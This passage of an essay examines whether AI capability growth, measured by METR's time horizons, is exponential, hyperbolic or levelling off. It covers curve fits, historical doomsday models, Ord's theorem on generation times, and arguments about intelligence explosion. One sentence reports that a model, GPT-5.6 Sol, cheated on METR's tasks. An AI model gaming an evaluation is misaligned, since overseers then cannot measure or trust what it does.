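| Since 2023 | 131 days | 34 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 84 hours |

The reported 27 hours falls between the forecasts from the two longer periods. Extrapolating the rate since 2024 gave a figure three times the reported one. All three forecasts were for only a year ahead and used the same data, yet the highest was almost five times the lowest.

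*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A doubling every 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold a year, so growth had not slowed by November 2026. One reason may be that AI is helping with the research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

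The measurements become less certain as the horizons get longer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. By May 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because just five of the 228 tasks were that long. The next month, METR could not give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

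The November update added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The 27-hour figure applies to tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models did less well on work that needs judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the record of exponential growth comes from tasks that a computer can check.

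### An S-curve fitted to the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that the horizons might already be levelling off. They took METR's figures for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

h(d) = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂).

Here h is the horizon, d is the model's release date, σ is the logistic function, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before publication.

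A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so an inflection on 6 June 2025 implies that the ceiling, γ, is twice the horizon on that date. On METR's old tasks, OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or just under three and a half hours. A curve with this ceiling can also pass within a few minutes of the later scores in the fit, which are 138 minutes for GPT-5 and 173 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

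Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the newest of those 15 models and scored 289 minutes on the same tasks, 40% above the implied ceiling. Its range was 110 to 1,268 minutes, so that result could have been luck. The later results are much harder to attribute to luck. They come from a task set that METR changed in January, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. But raising the ceiling by 55% brings it only to about 320 minutes, and even the low end of the range for Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, is well above that. The 27 hours reported in November is about eight times the original ceiling.

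The S-curve had fitted the existing data much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair, because their curve minimises errors in minutes and METR's minimises errors in the logarithm of minutes. When errors are measured in minutes, the newest models account for nearly all of the total. Missing GPT-5 by 30 minutes adds 900 to the total squared error, while getting GPT-2 wrong by a factor of ten adds almost nothing. The S-curve was therefore fitted mostly to the last few points, and it had one more adjustable parameter than the exponential.

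Ge and colleagues also offered a second model, which should be tested separately. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the ability of basic language models and the other for the reasoning that developers began training into them in 2024. The basic curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the model's estimate for the reasoning curve was 6 June 2026. This is Kurzweil's chain of S-curves with only two curves, so growth stops unless a third follows.

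The model's forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. Extending that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of about 5.4 hours on that date. By then the reasoning part was past its halfway point and the basic part was nearly flat, so the total could at most roughly double, which puts the second ceiling at about 11 hours. The November horizons are well above this ceiling too.

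Ge and colleagues said that they did not mean to offer a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They wanted to show that the same data could support a very different future, and they were right about that. METR avoids logistic curves for the same reason, since small changes in early data produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. If gains from reasoning do flatten and nothing replaces them, growth could still level off as Ge and colleagues described, but at a higher level.

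### What the minutes measure

A steady trend in time horizons does not necessarily mean steady progress, because ten-minute tasks may not be much harder for an AI than five-minute ones. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They dropped the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount, and estimated the relationship from the data instead.

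The estimated relationship between task length and difficulty was close to METR's assumption over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of 4 minutes and 15 minutes were about equally hard for the models. A model therefore needs far less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The new estimates predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did, and they differed most from METR's for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

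Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, the rescaled results almost matched METR's original chart. But they saw no guarantee that the relationship between human time and difficulty will hold for tasks longer than those METR has tested. If there is another stretch where difficulty barely rises, say between one-week and one-month tasks, horizons could lengthen quickly with little real progress. Where difficulty rises steeply, progress would seem to have stalled.

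The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons after allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. A bias that grows with task length would change the slope, and could arise if METR's strongest human testers took the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

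### Horizons inside AI companies

In November 2026 Ramez Naam, a writer and investor known for forecasting the fall in solar prices, argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. He used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI for research. He found that the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and unclear or impossible tasks. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

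Such a gap could have several causes. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while office work often involves unstated aims and partly documented code. METR acknowledges this difference and has found that models do worse on messier tasks. Its human testers are also new to each task. An expert who already knows the code may need only a tenth of the time, so the same work counts as a much shorter task inside a company.

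Choosing an 80% success rate makes the gap larger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to each month's two success rates gives rough estimates of the horizons. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 10 minutes in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16.

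This supports Naam's claim that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the forecasts implied. It also shows that the horizon's growth depends on the success rate used to define it. In OpenAI's data, the models became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. This may be partly because researchers who trust an agent more will probably give it harder tasks of the same length. OpenAI's agents also did better on some types of work than others, succeeding on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

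Naam acknowledges that exponential growth closes large gaps quickly. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at METR's latest rate and about two years at the five-month rate in OpenAI's data. If the 80% horizon keeps growing as slowly as it did between March and October, closing the gap would take roughly eight to ten years. The gap in growth rate therefore matters more to a long-range forecast than the gap in level, and the only data on the growth rate for real work cover a few months and come from one company.

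### A few doublings ahead and a few dozen

The next milestone for METR's trend is a working month, about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models will reach it around September 2027. If they return to the old seven-month pace, models will reach it around the middle of 2028. The two dates are less than a year apart, although one growth rate is nearly twice the other, and both are well within the five years that Kwa and colleagues allowed.

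A forecast of near-total power needs far more doublings, and small errors grow with each one. If the true growth rate is 10% lower than the estimate, a forecast made three doublings ahead is about 20% too high. The world's AI chips are 93 doublings short of Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, and the same mistake over 93 doublings makes the forecast more than 600 times too high. The error in the date is much smaller. With doublings every two years, the chips would match Lloyd's computer in 208 years instead of 187. A defender of the argument can fairly say that a forecast only 21 years off after two centuries would be a good one.

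That defence works only if the same trend lasts the whole way, and trends can stop, as the growth in processor speed did. Suppose that a trend has a 95% chance of surviving each doubling. Its chance of surviving three doublings is then 86%, and its chance of surviving 93 is less than 1%. If the chance per doubling is 99%, those figures rise to 97% and 39%. Nobody knows the true chance per doubling, and it may change from one doubling to the next, but it affects a long forecast far more than a short one.

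Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts are too short to support a forecast that needs 93 doublings. They reach at most twenty years ahead, and a cost that falls by 10% a year halves only about three times in that period. Even the fastest-improving chips go through little more than a dozen doublings in twenty years.

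## Whether growth can reach infinity in a finite time

The argument's third premise puts a date on near-unlimited power. An exponential curve can't supply one, because it is finite on every date. Anyone who wants infinity on the calendar has to assume that the percentage growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows. The usual way to write this assumption is

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is the quantity, k is a constant and r sets how strongly the speed of growth depends on the level already reached. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, which leaves the percentage rate unchanged, and the result is an ordinary exponential. If r is 2, doubling A quadruples the speed, so the percentage rate doubles as well.

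To solve the equation when r is not 1, divide both sides by A^r and integrate from the starting level A₀. The result is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−r) − (r − 1)kt]^(−1/(r−1)).

For r above 1, the bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at

t* = 1 / [(r − 1) · kA₀^(r−1)].

When r is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at time t*. The exponent outside it is negative, so A becomes infinite at that time, following the hyperbola C/(t* − t)^n, with n = 1/(r − 1). When r is below 1, the bracket grows and A rises more slowly than an exponential.

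The term kA₀^(r−1) is the percentage growth rate at the start, which makes the date easy to calculate. A quantity that now grows by 7% a year reaches infinity in about 14 years if r is 2, in 143 years if r is 1.1 and in 1,430 years if r is 1.01. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, was surprised that merely setting the exponent to 2 produced a singularity. He found that the singularity comes later as r approaches 1, but disappears only when r is exactly 1.

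This makes the premise very hard to test on data alone. With r at 1.01, the growth rate rises only from 7% to 7.5% while the quantity grows a thousandfold, which takes about a century. No historical record is accurate enough to distinguish this growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, from exponential growth, which never does.

### Super-exponential growth without a date

Growth need not follow a power of A. If its speed is any positive function f(A), the time needed to climb a small step dA is dA/f(A), and adding up the steps gives the time to infinity:

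t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

If this integral is finite, the quantity becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord calls the requirement that the integral be finite the blow-up condition, and it can fail even when growth is faster than any exponential. In Kurzweil's preferred equation, f(A) is proportional to A log A, so the percentage growth rate is proportional to log A, which rises without limit. But the time needed to reach A grows as log(log A), which also has no limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite.

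A quantity that doesn't reach infinity in a finite time can still become very large very quickly. If A starts at e, about 2.7, and follows the equation dA/dt = A log A, it passes 10⁹⁰ after 5.3 units of time and 10¹²⁰ after 5.6. Lloyd's estimates for the bits and operations of the observable universe are about that large. Reaching infinity in a finite time therefore matters a great deal to the literal reading of omnipotence but rather little to the moderate one.

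A small change in the growth rate can determine whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time. Moravec found that a growth rate of x(1 + log x) gives a double exponential with no singularity, while squaring the factor (1 + log x) produces one. Multiplying x(1 + log x) by a further logarithm of the logarithm does not produce a singularity.

His earlier equations show how small a change in the assumptions can decide the matter. Kurzweil's basic model, in which computing power is proportional to knowledge, yields a plain exponential. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, supposed that knowledge W raises both the power of each computer and the number of computers, so that total computing power grows as W². With a steady contribution from human researchers added, the equation becomes

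dW/dt = W² + 1.

The solution is W = tan t, which goes to infinity as t approaches π/2. Both models describe computers and knowledge improving each other, but this one reaches infinity in a finite time only because it has an extra factor of W.

### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) claimed to find a hyperbola of this kind in the history of world population. They gathered 24 estimates of the population at various dates between the time of Christ and 1958.

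They also proposed a mechanism. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and space, so their growth slows as the bottle fills, and a logistic curve describes them reasonably well. People can communicate, and so they can form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. Larger numbers then make the coalition more effective, and growth per head rises with population instead of falling. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote growth per head as a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population, so that

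dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

They left the data to determine k. The best value was 0.99, which makes the exponent on N about 2.01, and the fitted curve was

N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

Von Foerster's formula matched the 24 population estimates with a typical error of 7%. It gave 2026.87 as the date when population would become infinite, which is mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Von Foerster chose the 13th as a joke because it was his birthday.

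The purpose was partly serious. Optimists of the time thought technology would always feed a growing population, and pessimists expected famine. Von Foerster and colleagues replied that technology had kept up for a hundred generations and that our great-great-grandchildren would therefore be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They wanted governments to find a way to limit families to slightly more than two children.

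| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion | 8% too low |
| 1990 | 5.03 billion | 5.33 billion | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.88 billion | 6.17 billion | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.89 billion | 3.4 times too high |

On 13 November 2026 about 8.3 billion people were alive.

The formula's errors stayed within about 12% for forty years mostly by luck. It requires a growth rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which rises every year. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, above what the formula required, and then fell. By 1990 the formula required 2.7% a year, while the actual rate was about 1.7%. Population had risen above the formula's curve, and as growth slowed it happened to cross back below the curve in the mid-1990s. Comparing growth rates would have shown that the formula was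 failing long before comparing totals did.

The law had to fail in any case, because people can't reproduce fast enough to follow it. About a quarter of the world's people are women of childbearing age. If every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. The growth rate predicted by the law passed that limit at the end of 2022.

### Why population left the curve

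A hyperbola is hard to recognise by eye, but if N follows one with an exponent of 1, then 1/N falls in a straight line toward zero. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) plotted 1/N from 10,000 BCE to 2023. From about 1700 to 2000, the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, which largely confirms the 1960 result.

World population grew roughly exponentially until 3000 BCE, and then somewhat faster, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the year 3130. Around 1700, population growth became about four times as fast. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, because the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide was proportional to the rise in population for the next three centuries. On Yakovenko's figures, an Elizabethan with good data would have missed the doomsday date given by von Foerster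 and colleagues by 1,100 years, although they had written that Elizabeth I of England could have predicted it to within 110.

After 2000 the points bend away from the line. Yakovenko describes the bend with

1/N = √[(2030 − t)² + 32²] / C.

Long before 2030, the 32 makes almost no difference, so the formula nearly matches the old hyperbola. Close to 2030, the 32 keeps 1/N from reaching zero. Under this formula, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and drops to 5.8 billion by 2062.

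The 32 years come from fitting the data, but Yakovenko offers a reason for a number of that size. On a hyperbola, the time a population needs to grow by a fixed factor shrinks in proportion to the time left before the singularity. This growth time was about 300 years when 300 years were left, and about 100 years when 100 were left. He suggests that it cannot keep shrinking once it is as short as a human life, and in his formula it never drops below 64 years.

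This explains roughly when the departure came, but little about why. As countries grew richer, healthier and better educated, couples chose to have fewer children. The cooperation that von Foerster and colleagues described kept raising living standards, but people stopped responding by having larger families.

Yakovenko's peak also looks too early and too low. The world passed that peak of 8.23 billion people in about 2025 or 2026 and was still growing by about 70 million a year. Bradshaw et al. (2026) fitted a different model to the period of slowing growth and got a maximum of 11.7 to 12.4 billion between 2067 and 2076. Both curves describe the slowdown so far, but their peaks differ by about four billion people and four decades.

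### Hyperbolic growth in the world economy

The American economist Michael Kremer found an economic route to the same curve in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Suppose that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful and that an invention, once made, is free for all to use. Technology A then improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people, or (dA/dt)/A = gN. Suppose also that people live near subsistence, so that better technology feeds more people instead of making each one richer, and N rises in proportion to A. Put together, the two assumptions give

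dN/dt = gN²,

which is hyperbolic growth with r equal to 2. Kremer tested this against estimates reaching back a million years and found that population had indeed grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size.

His second test did not depend on the shape of a curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reached the others. They had, in order of size, from the Old World down to Tasmania. Four regions are a tiny sample, but the comparison supports the link between population and ideas in a way that another well-fitted hyperbola would not.

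In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman applied the idea to the total output of the world economy since 10,000 BCE. He added random shocks to the growth equation, so it yields a range of dates for infinite output instead of one. The median was 2047. Roodman did not believe output would become infinite, but he took the result as a sign that the economy is less stable over the long run than a few decades of steady growth suggest.

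Recent world output also fits a hyperbola badly. Bellina and colleagues find that world output since the year 700 follows a hyperbola with n equal to 2. If output were on a smooth curve with that exponent, reaching infinity in 2047, it would have been growing by about 7% a year in 2019, but it grew by about 3%. Its growth rate has not risen since the 1960s, when population growth also peaked.

Kremer's mechanism explains the coincidence. Higher output used to support more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. Once families stopped growing with income, more output no longer brought proportionally more inventors. Many of those who still expect explosive growth think AI could restore this feedback loop, because a society that can run researchers on computers can use its output to buy more researchers.

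### What a singularity in a model signals

Physicists have some reason to take the singularity in a fitted curve seriously. In certain crystals, a measure of the response to an electric field rises hyperbolically as the temperature approaches a critical value, and the crystal changes its structure at that value. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted hyperbolas to population and economic data in 2001, interpreted the singularity as a sign of a coming change of regime. Golosovsky, in *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth*, also uses the physics of phase transitions like the crystal's to study the slowdown in population growth.

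Bellina and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that the singularity is a product of approximating growth as a smooth flow. They derive hyperbolic growth from the combination of existing things, such as tools, into new ones. Under the smooth approximation, growth reaches infinity on a definite date, but when the process proceeds in separate steps, as invention does, growth is explosive yet remains finite at every date.

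World population partly supports both sides. The growth regime changed before the date at which the curve reaches infinity, as it had to. But the growth rate began to fall some sixty years before that date, and nothing in the equation indicated that the new regime would be one of small families. Famine, disease or another burst of growth would also have avoided infinity. The data don't determine the date precisely either. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette fitted the population data up to 2000 with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and the exponent n changed only from 0.88 to 1.14.

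So a singularity gives the latest date by which a model must fail. It doesn't give the date for near-unlimited power that the third premise requires, because growth may level off at a modest height.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

A better candidate for growth toward infinity would be a process in which the thing that grows also does the work. Ord tells a simple version. Computers double in speed every two years, and at some point AI programs take over the job of designing them. The first doubling takes the usual two years. The programs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on:

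2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

If the sum is S, the terms after the first add up to S/2, so S = 2 + S/2, which gives S = 4. The computers therefore go through infinitely many doublings in four years.

The idea comes from Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked with a slower rate, one doubling every four years, and a more gradual takeover. He let c be the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, with c = 1 at the start, and x the amount of computing that a dollar buys. His two equations were

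dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

Spending at rate R adds artificial scientists to the community, and a larger community lowers the price of computing faster. The constant A is set so that the original human community alone would double x every four years. The size of the community then becomes infinite after 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.51 years if R is 0.01, so a budget one hundredth as large makes the time less than five times as long.

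Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He identified the weak point as the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He called infinity "a bit high" but thought it very likely that the scientific community would grow a hundredfold within 11 years.

His equations would fail once the doubling time became too short for the work each doubling requires. In Ord's version, the 21st doubling takes one minute, in which the programs would have to think of a better chip, test the design, manufacture it and install it in the machines they run on.

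### Ord's theorem

Ord made this objection into a general result. A differential equation treats growth as a smooth flow in which every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice an AI system builds a successor, and the successor can contribute only when it is finished. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth cycle and Aₙ the ability reached at the end of it. Ability becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

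- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total;
- Aₙ eventually passes every finite level.

Ability reaches infinity in a finite time exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and ability has no ceiling. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains add up to a finite total. If ability has a ceiling, extra cycles cannot lift it above that ceiling. When both conditions hold, infinitely many cycles finish by a certain date, and ability passes every finite level before then.

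However large the gain per cycle, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the cycles shorten fast enough. If each cycle adds A² to A, for example, the continuous version is dA/dt = A², which starts at 1 and becomes infinite after one year. When each cycle takes a year, the same rule gives 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. After nine years A is above 10¹⁰⁰, but still finite. Ord gives more extreme examples. If cycle times shrink as 1/n, there is no singularity even when ability is multiplied by 2^A in every cycle. If they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, there is a singularity even when the nth cycle adds only 1/n to ability.

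Any minimum generation time, however small, therefore rules out reaching infinity in a finite time. Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, and improving how a model is trained takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes it capable, so he expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly.

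The physics of computing also suggests that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with limited energy needs a minimum time for each operation. Each cycle of improvement includes at least one operation, so only finitely many cycles fit in a finite time. Tipler's collapsing universe escapes this limit only because its available energy grows without bound as the end approaches.

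Growth can still be extremely fast even if it cannot reach infinity. If Ord's doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and no later doubling can take less than three months, growth then becomes exponential, with four doublings a year. On this schedule, the 93 doublings that separate the world's AI chips from Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would take 26 years, compared with nearly two centuries at a steady two years each. Ord expects a broadly similar pattern, with exponential growth at human speed, then rising growth rates as AI shortens the cycle, then a faster exponential once the cycle can shrink no further, and finally a plateau.

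An observer also cannot tell from a period of acceleration that a singularity is coming. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and this pattern continued indefinitely, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is finite at every date, though many people would call the growth hyperbolic. Ord suggests asking AI companies to report their generation times, because these bear more directly on the question than growth rates do.

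### AI 2027's shrinking doubling times

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Part of the supporting forecast used a series much like Solomonoff's. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineers can do, much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons to the level such a coder would need.

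They started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland put 45% of the probability, and Jurkovic 40%, on a case in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. (They put most of the rest on a constant doubling time.) The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on, and the total is

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

If each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months starting in March 2025, the horizon would become infinite in December 2028. This growth is hyperbolic. The horizon is inversely proportional to the time left before that date raised to the power n, where n is about 6.6, and it grows at a rate proportional to its own size raised to the power r, where r is about 1.15.

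Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of about a month and a half of work, which is ten doublings from 15 minutes. These take 45 months if each doubling takes 4.5 months, but 29 months if each doubling is faster than the last. In the latter case, the model completes infinitely many doublings by month 45. Lifland thought the horizon needed to be ten years of work, or about 16 doublings, which take 73 months at a constant pace and 37 months with shrinking doubling times. Assuming that doubling times shrink therefore makes a large difference even to a forecast that stops at a finite horizon.

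In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal attacked the assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, pointing out that the date of infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction with each doubling, not on how capable AI is at the start. Changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still produced superhuman coders within about a decade in the median run. In Jurkovic's calculation, starting 60 billion times lower adds nearly 36 doublings to the original ten, but these come last and are so short that together they delay the result by only 15 months.

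titotal also objected that the forecasters had fixed the 10% without any range of uncertainty and had given little reason for choosing it. Fitted to METR's data, a curve with shrinking doublings matched about as well as another super-exponential curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. By 2030 the first had reached infinity and the second had reached a horizon of a few months. titotal allowed that a curve which breaks down later can still serve as an approximation over a short period, but wanted evidence for this particular one.

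The forecasters accepted some of this. Lifland's revised time-horizon model of May 2025 moved his median for a superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* puts the full shift at August 2027 to November 2029, after corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Nine months of that shift came from fixing a single programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a rebuilt model that put full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than the original had, mainly because it better modelled how AI speeds up AI research.

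But they still expected that each doubling could take less time than the last, and said they should have given super-exponential growth more weight than 45%. One reason was that long tasks resemble each other more than short ones do, so going from a thousand-year task to a two-thousand-year task should require fewer new skills than going from one minute to two. The other was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. titotal had already found this idea unconvincing, because an AI with an infinite horizon would have to finish a task that takes a person forever.

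The second reason is valid, since the horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially if it ever becomes infinite. But that stage could begin when the horizon is a day or a century, and the argument gives no reason to prefer 10% to 2%.

Growth since then has fallen between the constant and shrinking doubling times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025. Twenty-one months later, the horizon would have been about 25 hours if it had doubled every 4.5 months, and about 62 hours if each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last. METR reported up to 27 hours. Its latest doubling time is 3.6 months, which is shorter than 4.5 but well above the 2.4 months expected by then in the shrinking case. The comparison is rough, because METR has changed its tasks and the forecast used the 80% horizon, but it suggests some acceleration, though less than in the shrinking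 case.

### Infinities that do no harm

The dispute over infinite horizons is partly about what a horizon measures. Engineers often rate a machine by the average time between failures. Measured in tasks, a system that fails once in 1,000 has an average run of 1,000. If it stops failing altogether, its average run becomes infinite, although its success rate has only risen from 99.9% to 100%. Ord compares this to an early mathematical description of the edge of a black hole, which contained an infinity that physicists later removed by choosing different coordinates.

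METR's time horizon behaves in a similar way. The 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes, and a lower β means success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. If α stays at 4.2, which means 98.5% success on one-minute tasks, the horizon is about two hours when β is 0.6, 273 hours when β is 0.3, and more than eight million years when β is 0.1. If β falls to zero, the horizon is infinite, but the model still fails 1.5% of the time.

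An infinite horizon of this kind is possible in a finite world, and it could even arrive on a date calculated in advance. Ord describes it as perfect reliability, for any duration, on the kinds of task in the test. A system with that reliability might still learn slowly or lack originality, and another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with far less computing.

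## Whether self-improving AI would sustain the growth

A fitted curve gives no reason why growth should continue, so the best way to repair the second premise is to identify something that would cause continued growth. If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, each improvement helps bring about the next.

I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, made this argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. In a passage that Ord quotes, Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make.

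His first step is fairly secure. If people built the machine and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, including itself. But the definition doesn't determine what happens after that. The successor might be only slightly better, and the next improvement might be much harder to find.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

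1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concluded from his premises that there will be AI++. He qualified every premise with "absent defeaters" to allow for a disaster, a decision not to build such machines, or an effort to prevent them. His timescales were also cautious. "Before long" meant within centuries, and "soon after" meant within decades in the second premise and within years in the third.

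For the first premise, Chalmers argued that engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence because blind evolution did, and because the brain is a physical system that a computer could in principle imitate. The second premise depends on whether people build the first AI with a method they can extend to make something smarter. Engineers can extend machine learning, for example with a better algorithm or a longer training run. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can extend that method in the same way.

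The third premise rests on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose an AI is 10% more intelligent than its designers and can therefore design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. If this continues, intelligence grows by a factor of 1.1ⁿ after n generations, which passes 1,000 after 73 generations.

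A small departure from proportionality changes the result completely. If each generation's percentage gain is nine-tenths of the one before (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), intelligence levels off at about 2.65 times its starting level.

### Thorstad's objections

Chalmers supported the thesis with the example of Turing, who was a somewhat better designer than the average person but produced the computer, where the average person would have produced nothing important. According to an Effective Altruism Forum summary of *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, he objects that a single case from the early days of computing, before the easy ideas had been used up, can't show that the returns hold up over dozens of generations. He also points out that some of Turing's colleagues may have been just as intelligent but worse at design.

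Chalmers can answer the point about Turing's colleagues by replacing general intelligence in his argument with any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as skill at designing AI. A defender must then also show that other abilities rise with that skill, which seems plausible. Thorstad's objection to relying on one early case still applies.

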